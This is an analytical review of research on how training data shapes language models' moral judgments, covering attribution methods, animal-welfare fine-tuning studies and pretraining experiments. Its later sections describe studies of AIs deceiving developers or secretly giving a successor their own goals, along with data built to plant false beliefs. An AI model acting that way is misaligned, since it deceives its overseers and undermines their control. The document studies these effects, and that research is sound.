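The researchers also sorted the matching phrases by type. Vocabulary from moral theory, such as "categorical imperative" or the names of philosophers, was most common for MoralExceptQA, one of the English benchmarks, and for the ETHICS sections on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue. It was almost absent from the commonsense section.

If OLMo strongly tended to survey theories, it should have mentioned them in commonsense cases too. The near absence of matches there is only weak evidence that OLMo lacks this tendency, because the prompt asked for a brief explanation and the search covered only phrases that matched the training data.

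### How much did the model copy?

According to the paper, about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched retrieved training text word for word. The researchers conclude that OLMo abstracts from varied sources rather than reproducing memorized moral judgments. They also report that correct and incorrect answers overlapped equally with the training text, so copying did not explain OLMo's successes.

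It is unclear what the 3.1% measures. The main text calls it a share of tokens, but the appendix calls it "span density" and says that the search capped span density at 0.05. In OLMoTrace, that cap limits the number of matching runs, or spans, for each token of the answer. If 3.1% is also a number of spans per token, it does not show that copying was rare. Imagine an answer of 180 tokens that a model copied whole from one web page, in six sentences of 30 tokens each. Because a span cannot continue into the next sentence, the tool would find six spans, and the density would be

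6 / 180 ≈ 3.3%.

A completely copied answer would then score about the same as OLMo's actual answers. We could also learn little from the equal scores of correct and incorrect answers, since both would be close to the same ceiling. If the figure is a true share of tokens, it is still a minimum, because the tool discards the less distinctive matches before the count.

The location of the matches is also less informative than it seems, because the prompts asked for the decision as a single digit, usually 1 or 0, which left almost no text to match. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the part of the answer where OLMo thought through the problem, 12% were in its final explanation, and only about 1% were in the decision. A memorized verdict written out in words, such as "lying to her would be wrong", would count as part of the thinking.

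Any such figure also needs a baseline. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of a text found in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. When models did ordinary writing tasks, this share averaged about 7% to 15%, depending on the model. It was at least three times as high for explanations as for creative writing, and more than 27% for encyclopedia-style articles. The median for human writing was zero for each type of text compared.

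To interpret the result for moral answers, researchers could run the same search on OLMo's answers to nonmoral questions in the same format, and on explanations that people wrote for the same moral questions. If 3.1% is a true share of tokens and these comparisons show that it is low, that would be evidence against the idea that OLMo recites whole arguments along with their verdicts. OLMo could still be using a learned formula, because a formula can be filled in with new words every time.

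### Patterns that exact matching misses

Shaib and colleagues found that OLMo sometimes kept the structure of a training passage but changed the words. One passage contained "may veer into the quartiers of irritation", and OLMo wrote "could veer into the quarters of annoyance". When they prompted OLMo with the openings of frequently repeated passages, it reproduced 5.3% of the passages exactly, or 6.4% if they counted any continuation with the same parts of speech.

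Even small changes in wording can make an exact search miss a source. *OLMoTrace* had this problem when *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on copies of code with the variables renamed. Each new name interrupted the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. An exact search could miss an essay's argument in the same way if a model changed a few words in each sentence.

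Two moral essays can follow the same formula, stating a thesis, applying two theories and returning to the thesis, without sharing any long phrase or sentence pattern. To find this formula in training data, a search would have to compare the function of each paragraph, as *Argument Collapse* did for essays on public debates.

### Estimating influence

Other methods estimate how training on a document would change the model, so a document can count as influential even if it shares no phrases with the answer.

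Let L(a) be the model's loss on an answer a, a number that is high when the model considers the answer unlikely. Its gradient g(a) describes how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. One small training step on a document d changes the parameters by −η g(d), where η is the size of the step. The loss on the answer then changes by approximately

ΔL(a) ≈ −η g(a) · g(d).

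Training on the document makes the answer more likely if the product g(a) · g(d) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Influence functions, the best-known version of this idea, also use second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the answer's likelihood would differ if the document had counted slightly more throughout training.

A small change to the same calculation could separate verdicts from style. For a yes-or-no dilemma, a researcher could replace L(a) with log p(no) − log p(yes), where p is the probability the model gives each answer. A document would then score highly only if it moved the model toward "yes". An essay that taught the model to write "on the other hand" but had no effect on its choice would score near zero.

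*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions to compare factual questions with reasoning questions that required the same procedure with different numbers. The models depended more on individual documents for factual answers than for reasoning. For reasoning, the same documents tended to help with different questions of the same type. Moral reasoning may work differently, but if it works the same way, a model could learn the essay formula from thousands of essays without depending heavily on any one of them.

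#### Disagreement between methods

Liu and colleagues consider influence functions computationally intractable for training data of trillions of tokens, so they chose exact matching and assumed that similar text is likely to be influential. A comparison from November 2026 suggests that this assumption is risky.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods of four kinds: those based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and scored the same documents with every method. For random pairs of documents, they tested how often one method's scores predicted which document would score as more influential under another method, where guessing would be right half the time.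 Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used similarity of meaning.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that each method grouped together. Methods based on shared words often picked up repeated instructions in the prompts, while those based on gradients or internal states tended to group examples that called for similar behavior. The researchers conclude that shared words alone may be a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning, and that a fuller account may require several kinds of methods. They also warn that someone could choose whichever method gives the result they want.

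This applies to *OLMoTrace* only indirectly, because the word-based methods in the comparison scored whole documents and did not look for long exact matches. The study covered fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is right. But if a search for shared phrases and a gradient method both linked a model's verdicts to formulaic essays, their agreement would be better evidence than either result alone.

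Retraining the model would test attributions more directly, but it also takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check attributions this way.

### Comparing a corpus's positions with a model's

A cheaper approach is to ignore individual documents and ask whether a model's positions resemble those of its training data as a whole. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for eight political issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They had a language model label the position of each politically engaged document in a sample, then gave each dataset a score on each issue:

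(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

For example, 60 documents in favor and 40 against give a score of 0.2. The models' scores came from their answers to 239 policy statements, each put to them 2,160 times in 72 versions.

Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation between their scores averaged 0.88. It was already 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its pretraining data, so the resemblance does not depend on post-training. The lowest correlation was 0.66, for a model that often failed to give a valid answer. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

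The high correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it would be if the datasets differed more. The four pretraining datasets' scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably have matched a dataset it never saw almost as well as the one it was trained on. The post-training data also leaned the same way, which makes it hard to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

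The same method could work for moral questions. Researchers could label the verdicts in web pages about euthanasia, animal testing or the trolley problem, and record separately whether each page reaches its verdict by counting lives. They could then test whether a model's answers resemble formulaic essays more than other moral writing. This test requires the two kinds of text to reach different verdicts or give different reasons. If they largely agree, as the political datasets did, researchers will have to change the training text to learn whether the essays affect the model's answers.

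## Fine-tuning on moral passages that differ in one feature

*Assert, don't describe* is the closest published test of how the form of moral writing changes a model's position. In it, Jasmine Brazilek and Harper Dunn fine-tuned two small models on short passages about animals. The models preferred pro-welfare answers more strongly after training on confident, moralizing passages than after training on cautious or descriptive ones. It is less clear whether the models learned a position or only a way of writing.

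### The passages

Brazilek and Dunn wrote 1,000 pairs of passages on 100 topics, such as fish farming, laboratory animals and slaughter audits. The two passages in each pair share a topic and are meant to differ in only one of ten linguistic features, with 100 pairs per feature. Each passage is a sentence or two, about 140 characters.

One topic is an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. In the pair that differs in moral vocabulary, one passage mentions "a moral duty to extract trapped animals" and calls neglecting them cruelty. The other mentions a protocol for extracting them and warns that leaving them there increases the risk of contamination.

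For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that have it and another copy on the 100 that lack it. They repeated this with five random seeds and two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 200 fine-tuned models.

The pairs don't perfectly isolate their features. The moral-vocabulary example changes the reason for rescuing the animal as well as the words. In the severity-of-harm pair, the animal is bleeding in one passage and resting calmly in the other, so the facts differ too.

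### The preference score

To measure the effect, Brazilek and Dunn used 50 questions, each with a pro-welfare answer aᵢ and an opposing answer mᵢ. The model doesn't write anything. The researchers compute how probable it considers each answer, adjust for length, and average the differences:

S = (1/50) Σ [ log p(aᵢ) / |aᵢ| − log p(mᵢ) / |mᵢ| ],

where |a| is an answer's length in tokens. A positive score means that the model prefers the pro-welfare answers on average. One question asks whether consumers should switch to cage-free eggs. The pro-welfare answer calls this "the right ethical choice", while the other accepts that caged hens suffer but concludes that the costs outweigh the gains.

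The two answers to each question use nearly the same animal-welfare vocabulary. The researchers added this requirement after a failed attempt in which they measured how well each fine-tuned model predicted text about animal welfare. The apparently strong effects of moral vocabulary and hedging almost disappeared when both passages in a pair used the same animal-welfare words. Fine-tuning had made words such as "cruelty" more predictable to the models without changing which position they favored.

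### Results on the two models

The table shows Llama's preference scores for five of the features. Before fine-tuning, its score was 0.774.

| Feature | Trained on passages with it | Trained on passages without it | Difference | Also significant on Mistral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.688 | 0.496 | +0.192 | no |
| Moral vocabulary | 0.891 | 0.717 | +0.174 | yes |
| Emotion words | 0.656 | 0.485 | +0.171 | no |
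| Hedging | 0.663 | 0.805 | −0.142 | yes |
| Concrete sensory detail | 0.679 | 0.742 | −0.064 | yes |

Four other features also raised Llama's score: words of praise or blame, narrative structure, severe harm, and events set in the present. Writing in the first person made no significant difference. (The abstract counts eight significant features, but its own list has nine, and so does the conclusion.)

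Most of the effects were weaker on Mistral. Hedging lowered Mistral's score by 0.096, about two-thirds of the effect on Llama. Six features had significant effects: moral vocabulary, narrative structure, severe harm, present timing, hedging and concrete detail.

#### Correcting for ten comparisons

With ten features and the usual threshold of p < 0.05, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005. On Mistral, the effects of certainty, emotion words, praise or blame, and first-person writing are not significant even at the uncorrected threshold, so at most six effects can remain significant after the correction. On Llama, at most nine can.

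Whether an individual effect remains significant at 0.005 depends on how much it varied between seeds. In a t-test on five paired runs, the average difference must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences to reach 0.05, and 2.5 times to reach 0.005. Llama's certainty effect would meet the stricter threshold if its standard deviation were below 0.077. The effect of concrete detail is the most doubtful of the five in the table because its standard deviation would have to be below 0.026.

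The six features that were significant on both models have better support. If a feature had no real effect and the two models' results were independent, the chance of significant results in the same direction on both would be 2 × 0.025² = 0.00125, which is below the corrected threshold. But the results aren't fully independent, because both models were given the same passages and questions.

A more serious problem is that every seed repeats the training on the same 100 passages. A small p-value therefore shows that these passages would probably have the same effect again, but another 100 passages with the same feature might not.

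The results for certainty and hedging show how much this could matter. Both features contrast confident statements with tentative ones, and in both cases the confident passages led to higher scores. But Llama scored 0.688, below its starting score, after fine-tuning on the confident passages written for the certainty feature, and 0.805, above its starting score, after fine-tuning on those written for the hedging feature. This difference of 0.117 is nearly as large as the hedging effect.

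#### Most training lowered Llama's score

Before fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, so each could switch to that answer on only two. The experiment mostly measured how well the models kept their initial preference.

Fine-tuning usually weakened Llama's preference. When the passages had the feature being tested, Llama's score ended above the baseline for only three of the ten features (moral vocabulary, praise or blame, and severe harm). Certainty had the largest effect, but both kinds of passage lowered the score, confident ones by 0.086 and tentative ones by 0.278. Mistral's score ended above its baseline of 0.594 for seven features, though often only slightly (0.610 for certainty).

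Brazilek and Dunn suggest that the passages replaced a broad range of writing about animals with a narrow one. To check this, they would need to fine-tune a model on equally short passages about something unrelated. If that model's score also fell, the cause would be the fine-tuning itself rather than what the passages said about animals.

A study of formulaic essays would have the same ceiling effect if it used the switch version of the trolley problem, because nearly all models already choose to save the five.

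### Did the models learn a position or a style?

Brazilek and Dunn explain their results by proposing that a model learns a position only if the text asserts one, and otherwise learns just the scene described. This fits the moral-vocabulary passages, which do take a position, but it fits the certainty passages poorly. In their example, the confident passage says that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" an animal's presence in the shaft, and the tentative one says that early data suggest it. Neither says anything about how people should treat animals, yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama.

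Style is another possible explanation. In the sample questions, the pro-welfare answers are emphatic and end in a flat verdict, while the opposing answers concede that animals suffer and then say that something else matters more. The paper notes a slight difference of this kind across the 50 questions. Training on confident sentences could therefore make the pro-welfare answers more probable because they sound confident.

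A fairer test would have each side argue in both styles. These answers to the cage-free question are invented:

| | Flat verdict | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| For switching | Caged hens suffer, so switching is right. | Cage-free eggs cost more, but the hens' suffering matters more. |
| Against switching | Cage-free eggs cost too much, so switching is wrong. | Caged hens suffer, but the cost of switching matters more. |

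The study's sample questions compare the top-left answer with the bottom-right one. Call the model's preference for the first of these A. Let B be its preference for the top-right answer over the bottom-left one, where the styles are reversed. If position and style add up independently, then

position = (A + B) / 2 and style = (A − B) / 2.

Suppose confident training text raises A by 0.19. If it also raises B by 0.19, the model's position has changed, but if it lowers B by 0.19, only the model's stylistic preference has changed. We can't tell which happened from the published effects, because they cover only A.

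### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

Brazilek and Dunn both work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small organization that studies how to make AI systems more compassionate, especially toward animals. One of CaML's several related studies, *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), examined real writing instead of constructed pairs. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that includes one of the paper's authors, had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles, often adding sections on the animal-welfare records of restaurants, supermarkets and politicians.

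They estimated the edits' influence with two gradient-based attribution methods. For one, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. In each of the five runs, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare were all edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as expected by chance.

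This shows that the edits' influence depended on the topic of the question, but it is unsurprising that text about animal welfare mattered more than random passages for questions on that subject. The paper says that separating the effect of the volunteers' framing from that of the topic would require a comparison with other people's writing on the same subject.

In another test, a model fine-tuned on the edits had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal-welfare text, compared with 12.4 for one fine-tuned on the random passages and 11.9 for the original model. The abstract calls this text held-out, but the methods section describes testing on the same two collections used for training. Either way, the result doesn't show that the model became more favorable to animals, because Brazilek and Dunn later found that familiar vocabulary alone can produce such a drop in perplexity.

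The two studies also seem to disagree about what kind of writing has the most influence. Among the Wikipedia edits, sections with specific commitments, organizations and years had the most. Brief statements of politicians' positions had the least, which is the opposite of what "assert a position" would suggest. Much of the conflict is explained by the studies' different measures. Dates and names help a model predict facts about a supermarket's egg policy, but they needn't affect its moral judgment of the policy.

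Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits must already affect frontier models, and estimate that the signal is only about two to five times weaker there than in their experiments. But that estimate compares the sizes of two pretraining corpora, whereas they measured the edits' influence by fine-tuning on a set in which half of the documents were edits. The edits make up a tiny share of a web corpus, and the study did not measure their effect at that proportion.

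### Instilling compassion with templated documents

Training text can shift a model's moral answers without stating a moral demand. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had a language model write thousands of documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, eight document types and seven styles of reasoning. The documents presented concern for animals as something that competent institutions and AI systems naturally have, but contained no instruction to care about animals. By design, they also repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations".

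A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on these documents scored 76.8% on ANIMA, the group's test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40.4%. The models trained on documents also showed more compassion toward humans, who did not appear in the documents.

This is some of the best evidence that formulaic text can change moral answers, because the documents share a template and much of their wording. But the comparison doesn't show that the formula caused the change. The first model trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second on 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh would need a third set of documents, with the same message and length but more varied writing, to separate the effect of repetition from that of the message.

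The advantage also faded with ordinary instruction tuning. After 2,500 examples, the two models scored 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

#### What helpfulness training removed

*Helpfulness Hurts* compared two kinds of further training on a similar model trained toward compassion, which initially scored 60.2% on ANIMA's English questions. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7%. After fine-tuning on the same amount of coding data, the score was 65.2%, not significantly different from the initial score.

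Training on coding did not always preserve the model's compassion. When the training used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, the score fell to 30.3% after coding training and 15.4% after helpfulness training. The two runs also used different reward models, so the subject of the training may not explain the gap.

The helpfulness data may have damaged the model more generally. About a tenth of the sampled answers contained garbled text. The model's score also fell from 56% to 22% on ANIMA's control questions, which test whether it withholds moral concern from things that plainly can't feel. Caring less about animals should not by itself have lowered that score.

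The study's result for broader moral reasoning is less secure. In an English-only run, the model trained on coding data beat the one trained on helpfulness data by 25.5 points. In a multilingual run that also included 67 English questions, the gap on those questions was only 2.8 points and not significant. Only the first run provides evidence that helpfulness training lowered the starting model's score.

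Another problem is that the scoring can reward formulaic answers. One question asks how much the total population of microbes on Jupiter's moon Europa should matter when a drilling project would kill 10,000 of them. An answer that got full marks begins its comparison with "On one side stands the principle of individual worth", sets utilitarianism on the other, and ends by calling for a balance. The invented trolley essay has a similar structure. If the judge, a small Gemini model, generally gives such answers high scores, a higher score may partly mean that a model's answers have become more formulaic.

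### What the findings predict for formulaic essays

None of these experiments tested whether a model decides by counting how many people are affected. In the sample questions from *Assert, don't describe*, the opposing answer usually weighs costs and benefits, so a higher preference score could mean that the model has become less inclined to weigh outcomes. The passages are also too short to have the structure of an essay.

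With those limits, the results suggest that parts of a formulaic essay may have opposing effects. The trolley essay opens and closes with a confident claim that saving five is better than saving one, and its moral vocabulary should strengthen that claim's effect on the model. The paired strengths and weaknesses in the middle, and the remark that there is "no easy answer", should weaken it. We can't calculate the net effect by adding +0.174 for moral vocabulary to −0.142 for hedging, because Brazilek and Dunn never tested features in combination.

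The effect should also depend on whether essays agree. If most trolley essays endorse pulling the switch, their confident claims push the model toward that verdict. Essays on euthanasia argue for both sides, so their verdicts may largely cancel out, and the model could learn the essays' shared structure without learning a settled view.

Other research suggests that models can learn from text that withholds a position. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions reflected one of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable, but at most 1.2% of them contained a word naming the belief. On parts of a questionnaire unlike the training material, the models still chose replies expressing that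 belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. When one model was trained on only the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to infer, the effect fell by about four points.

These were beliefs about the self, not moral views. But if moral views work similarly, a model could learn from essays to judge choices by how many people they affect, even if the essays only use this method repeatedly and never defend it.

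Wu and colleagues also varied who was speaking. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. An essay that says "a utilitarian would pull the switch" also attributes the verdict to someone else, and by analogy this might weaken the verdict's influence without removing it.

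Criticizing a view may not stop a model from learning it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that told a false story, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 meters, and repeatedly warned that it was false. The models then answered a wide range of questions as if the story were true, although they recognized it as false when given the same documents in a prompt. The result may not carry over to moral rules, since they aren't factual claims. If it does, an essay that explains headcounting and then rejects it could still make a model more likely to count heads.

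## Pretraining with a kind of text removed or added

To learn what a model would have been like without some of its web text, researchers have to pretrain it again on a changed corpus, because fine-tuning only adds text to a model that has already learned from the web. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI systems. They suspected that stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or seize power lead models to predict such behavior from an AI, and to behave that way when a prompt identifies them as AIs.

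### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of DCLM, the filtered web crawl, and then from 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. By design, only the text about AI differed:

- *Unfiltered:* the corpus as it was.
- *Filtered:* the corpus without most of its text about AI.
- *Bad examples added:* the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts against the interests of the people it works for.
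- *Good examples added:* the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents in which the AI makes the acceptable choice.

The synthetic documents totaled 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining, about 1% of each stage. They included news articles, research papers and lecture transcripts, and also explained why the AI avoided the other option.

To make the filtered corpus, the researchers wrote a blocklist of almost 700 terms. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", were enough to remove a page by themselves. Others removed a page only in combination, such as a mention of something like a robot along with a word like "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The researchers filled the gap by repeating randomly chosen pages from the remaining data, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens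 out of 500 billion.

The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 documents they had labeled as showing AIs or similar beings in conflict with people, and they accepted many false positives to achieve this. For example, the list would also have removed a page about a school robotics club's goals for the year.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts on AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The textbook questions therefore test whether an effect extends to situations the documents didn't describe.

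### What removing and adding text did

The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what the AI's developers or users want. For the last two columns, all four models had the same post-training, and a system prompt (standing instructions given before the question) called the model "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
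|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Bad examples raised the base model's rate by 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the others.

The filtered model matters most for the claim about moral essays, because only its result shows how ordinary web text had been affecting the model. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But this is also the least secure of the main results. The unfiltered model's rate was not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and that model had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, which moves the score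 of a model with this tendency closer to 50%.

Unlike the rest, the unfiltered model took its pretraining from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text that could teach a model about dangerous biology. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of cost. Their standard errors of 1 or 2 points reflect differences between eight versions of the prompt, and two training runs on identical data might differ by more. After post-training, the unfiltered and filtered models differed by 4 to 10 points on the article questions, depending on the system prompt.

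#### Bad examples and a better final model

The model with bad examples had the highest misalignment rate in the table before post-training, yet its rate afterward was 21%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behavior may make it easier for post-training to target.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found something similar with toxic language. Adding posts from the forum 4chan to a clean corpus made the base model more toxic than one trained on the clean corpus alone, but less toxic once the researchers steered both models away from toxicity. If this holds for moral reasoning, a model that had never seen a formulaic essay could be harder to train out of writing one. This would matter only if post-training discouraged such essays, and nothing suggests that it usually does.

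#### Is adding better than removing?

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good text works far better than removing bad text. Their comparison gave adding an advantage, because they wrote thousands of documents for each situation in the article questions, while the blocklist was not tailored to the test. The textbook questions reduce this advantage, but the model with good examples still did better on them than the filtered one, at 6% against 22% (lower is better).

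In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added fiction during midtraining, and this less targeted text did much worse than the synthetic documents. One set consisted of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion. The other consisted of stories about a virtuous being with an invented label. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and that these stories mostly avoided the high-stakes situations in the test. The text that did well was dense and covered the right situations, so the same results shouldn't be expected from just any morally good writing.

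Adding the good examples and filtering the corpus worked slightly better than adding the examples alone. The model trained with both chose the misaligned action on 4% of article questions before post-training and 7% afterward, compared with 9% at both stages without the filter.

### Adding the text late

The researchers also tried adding the good examples only near the end of training, using about 0.5 billion tokens of them instead of 5.5 billion. These are the misalignment rates on the article questions, in percent:

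| When the model saw good examples | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Throughout training | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Midtraining only | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Short extra stage after midtraining | 1 | 15 | 9 |

The paper says midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. It captured about four-fifths of the improvement in the post-trained model with the system prompt, but only about half without it. The extra stage did better with the same amount of synthetic text.

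Bad examples also had more effect when they came late. Adding them only in midtraining raised the base model's rate to 67%. The rate was still 42% after post-training with the system prompt, twice that of the model that had seen them throughout. A developer concerned about formulaic essays might therefore start with the midtraining mix, where each document seems to have more effect.

Good examples modestly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 45% when the examples ran throughout training and to 47% when they came late. Some individual scores fell more. With examples throughout, the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%. With late examples, the score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 53% to 47%. Since each version had only one run, some of this may be chance.

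### Experiments that measured values

Few other pretraining experiments have measured anything like moral judgment. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filtered text by how harmful it was, but its models combine filtering with other changes, including rewritten documents and moral education material, so they can't show what filtering does alone. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all, but it concerns general performance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the choice of base model affects values. It also says that filtering probably shapes models' moral "intuitions" more than people had recognized, but it didn't test a filter.

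The closest experiment is in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One version of the training data excluded documents that a classifier rated as harmful, about 5.5% of the tokens. Other versions kept those documents and added short reflections, written by a language model, on them and on an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and were written in the first person. Each judged the passage before it by a written list of values that the researchers call a constitution. Together, the reflections made up only 0.55% of the training text.

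After giving the models identical post-training, the researchers tested them on dilemmas from the AIRiskDilemmas benchmark. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The researchers inferred how each model ranked 16 values from its choices.

Removing the harmful documents hardly changed the top of the ranking. Learning and creativity ranked first in both the filtered and unfiltered models, whereas truthfulness and justice ranked first in models trained on reflections from the start of pretraining. Adding reflections from the start also lowered the rate of risky choices by 18.2 points compared with the unfiltered model. Adding them only in midtraining brought no such improvement.

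This last result seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding on late training. This is probably because their late documents described the same kinds of situations as their test questions, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that their reflections never targeted. Teaching a model what to do in a known situation may need much less early training than changing what it values in general.

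Removing text also had different results in the two studies, making a clear difference for Tice and colleagues and little for Minder and colleagues. Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed nearly all text about the subject of the questions, while Minder and colleagues' harm classifier removed a mixture, much of it harmless. Minder and colleagues had another model check 975 documents in the classifier's most harmful category, and it agreed with that label for 2.7% and judged 61% benign. They accepted this because adding a reflection to a harmless page does no damage, but it makes their filtered model a poor test of what happens when harmful text is removed.

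#### Does the form of the reflections matter?

Minder and colleagues also trained smaller models with the first-person reflections replaced by third-person ones or by plain summaries of the document. On a test of following the constitution, both kinds of model did about as well as models trained without reflections. So the form of a reflection can matter even when the surrounding text stays the same, although the summaries also left out the moral judgment.

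They also tried to avoid formulaic writing. Their rubric capped the scores of reflections with formulaic openers, and they rewrote their prompts to avoid generic templates "in which the topic could be swapped out", a flaw the invented trolley essay has. But they never trained a model on formulaic reflections for comparison, so we can't tell whether avoiding them affected the model's values.

### From text about AI to moral essays

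These experiments make the claim about moral essays more plausible by showing that text amounting to 1% of a corpus or less can greatly change a model's choices. However, several features of *Alignment Pretraining* make it a weak guide to what moral essays would do.

The blocklist removed both good and bad pages on a subject. A filter for formulaic essays would still leave the model with philosophy articles, advice columns and forum arguments about the same dilemmas. *Deep Ignorance* offers a better example of that kind of change. In the final stage of training, one of its filters replaced the documents it removed with others that the blocklist had also flagged but a second classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

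The synthetic documents also described what AIs do, and each prompt told the base model that it was an AI, so the model could answer by continuing a pattern. A trolley essay describes what people should do, or what a utilitarian would do, but not how AI assistants settle questions. The model would have to learn from it in a different way, by picking up the reasoning as its own or as the normal way to discuss ethics.

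One set of questions had 2,800 matching documents per question. The textbook questions had none, but they came from the same field and the same question-writing model, and dealt with much the same temptations to deceive people or gain power. On a personality questionnaire, the good examples lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed the five main personality traits. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect may be fairly narrow. Essays about trolleys could shape advice about a parent's care home only if the effect were wider than any they measured.

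Finally, a capable model can easily tell the aligned answers to their questions from the misaligned ones. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. All the good examples pushed toward the same kind of answer, whereas moral essays often disagree with one another, and many dilemmas have no agreed answer to score.

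### An experiment on moral essays

The same design would still suit the missing experiment outlined earlier, which would need five versions of one model:

| Version | Change to the training text |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | none |
| Essays removed | random pages take the place of formulaic moral essays |
| Essays replaced | careful moral writing of equal length, on the same topics, takes their place |
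| More essays | formulaic moral essays rise to about 1% of the text |
| Other form | moral text in another form rises by the same amount |

The last version could use letters in which people explain how they decided. The letters should cover the same dilemmas as the added essays and reach the same verdicts for the same main reasons, but without the opening thesis, the named theories or the paired pros and cons. Any difference between these two versions would then come from the essays' form. Without this control, a model trained on more essays might favor saving the greater number simply because its training data contained more arguments for saving the five.

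Adding essays to the corpus tests whether they can change a model's reasoning. A web corpus might contain too few essays to have that effect, so removing the existing ones is also necessary, to test whether they do change it.

#### How much text?

At 1%, the added essays would total 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining. If each essay is 1,100 tokens long, that is 5 million essays across the two stages. The new text should replace random pages so that all five versions stay the same length.

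A filter can remove only the formulaic moral essays that the corpus contains, and nobody has measured how many there are. If they made up 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens, the filter would remove 0.275 billion tokens, or about 250,000 essays. The blocklist for AI text removed a share nearly 200 times as large. A removal experiment could easily find no effect at this scale, so the count described earlier, using Essential-Web's labels, should come first.

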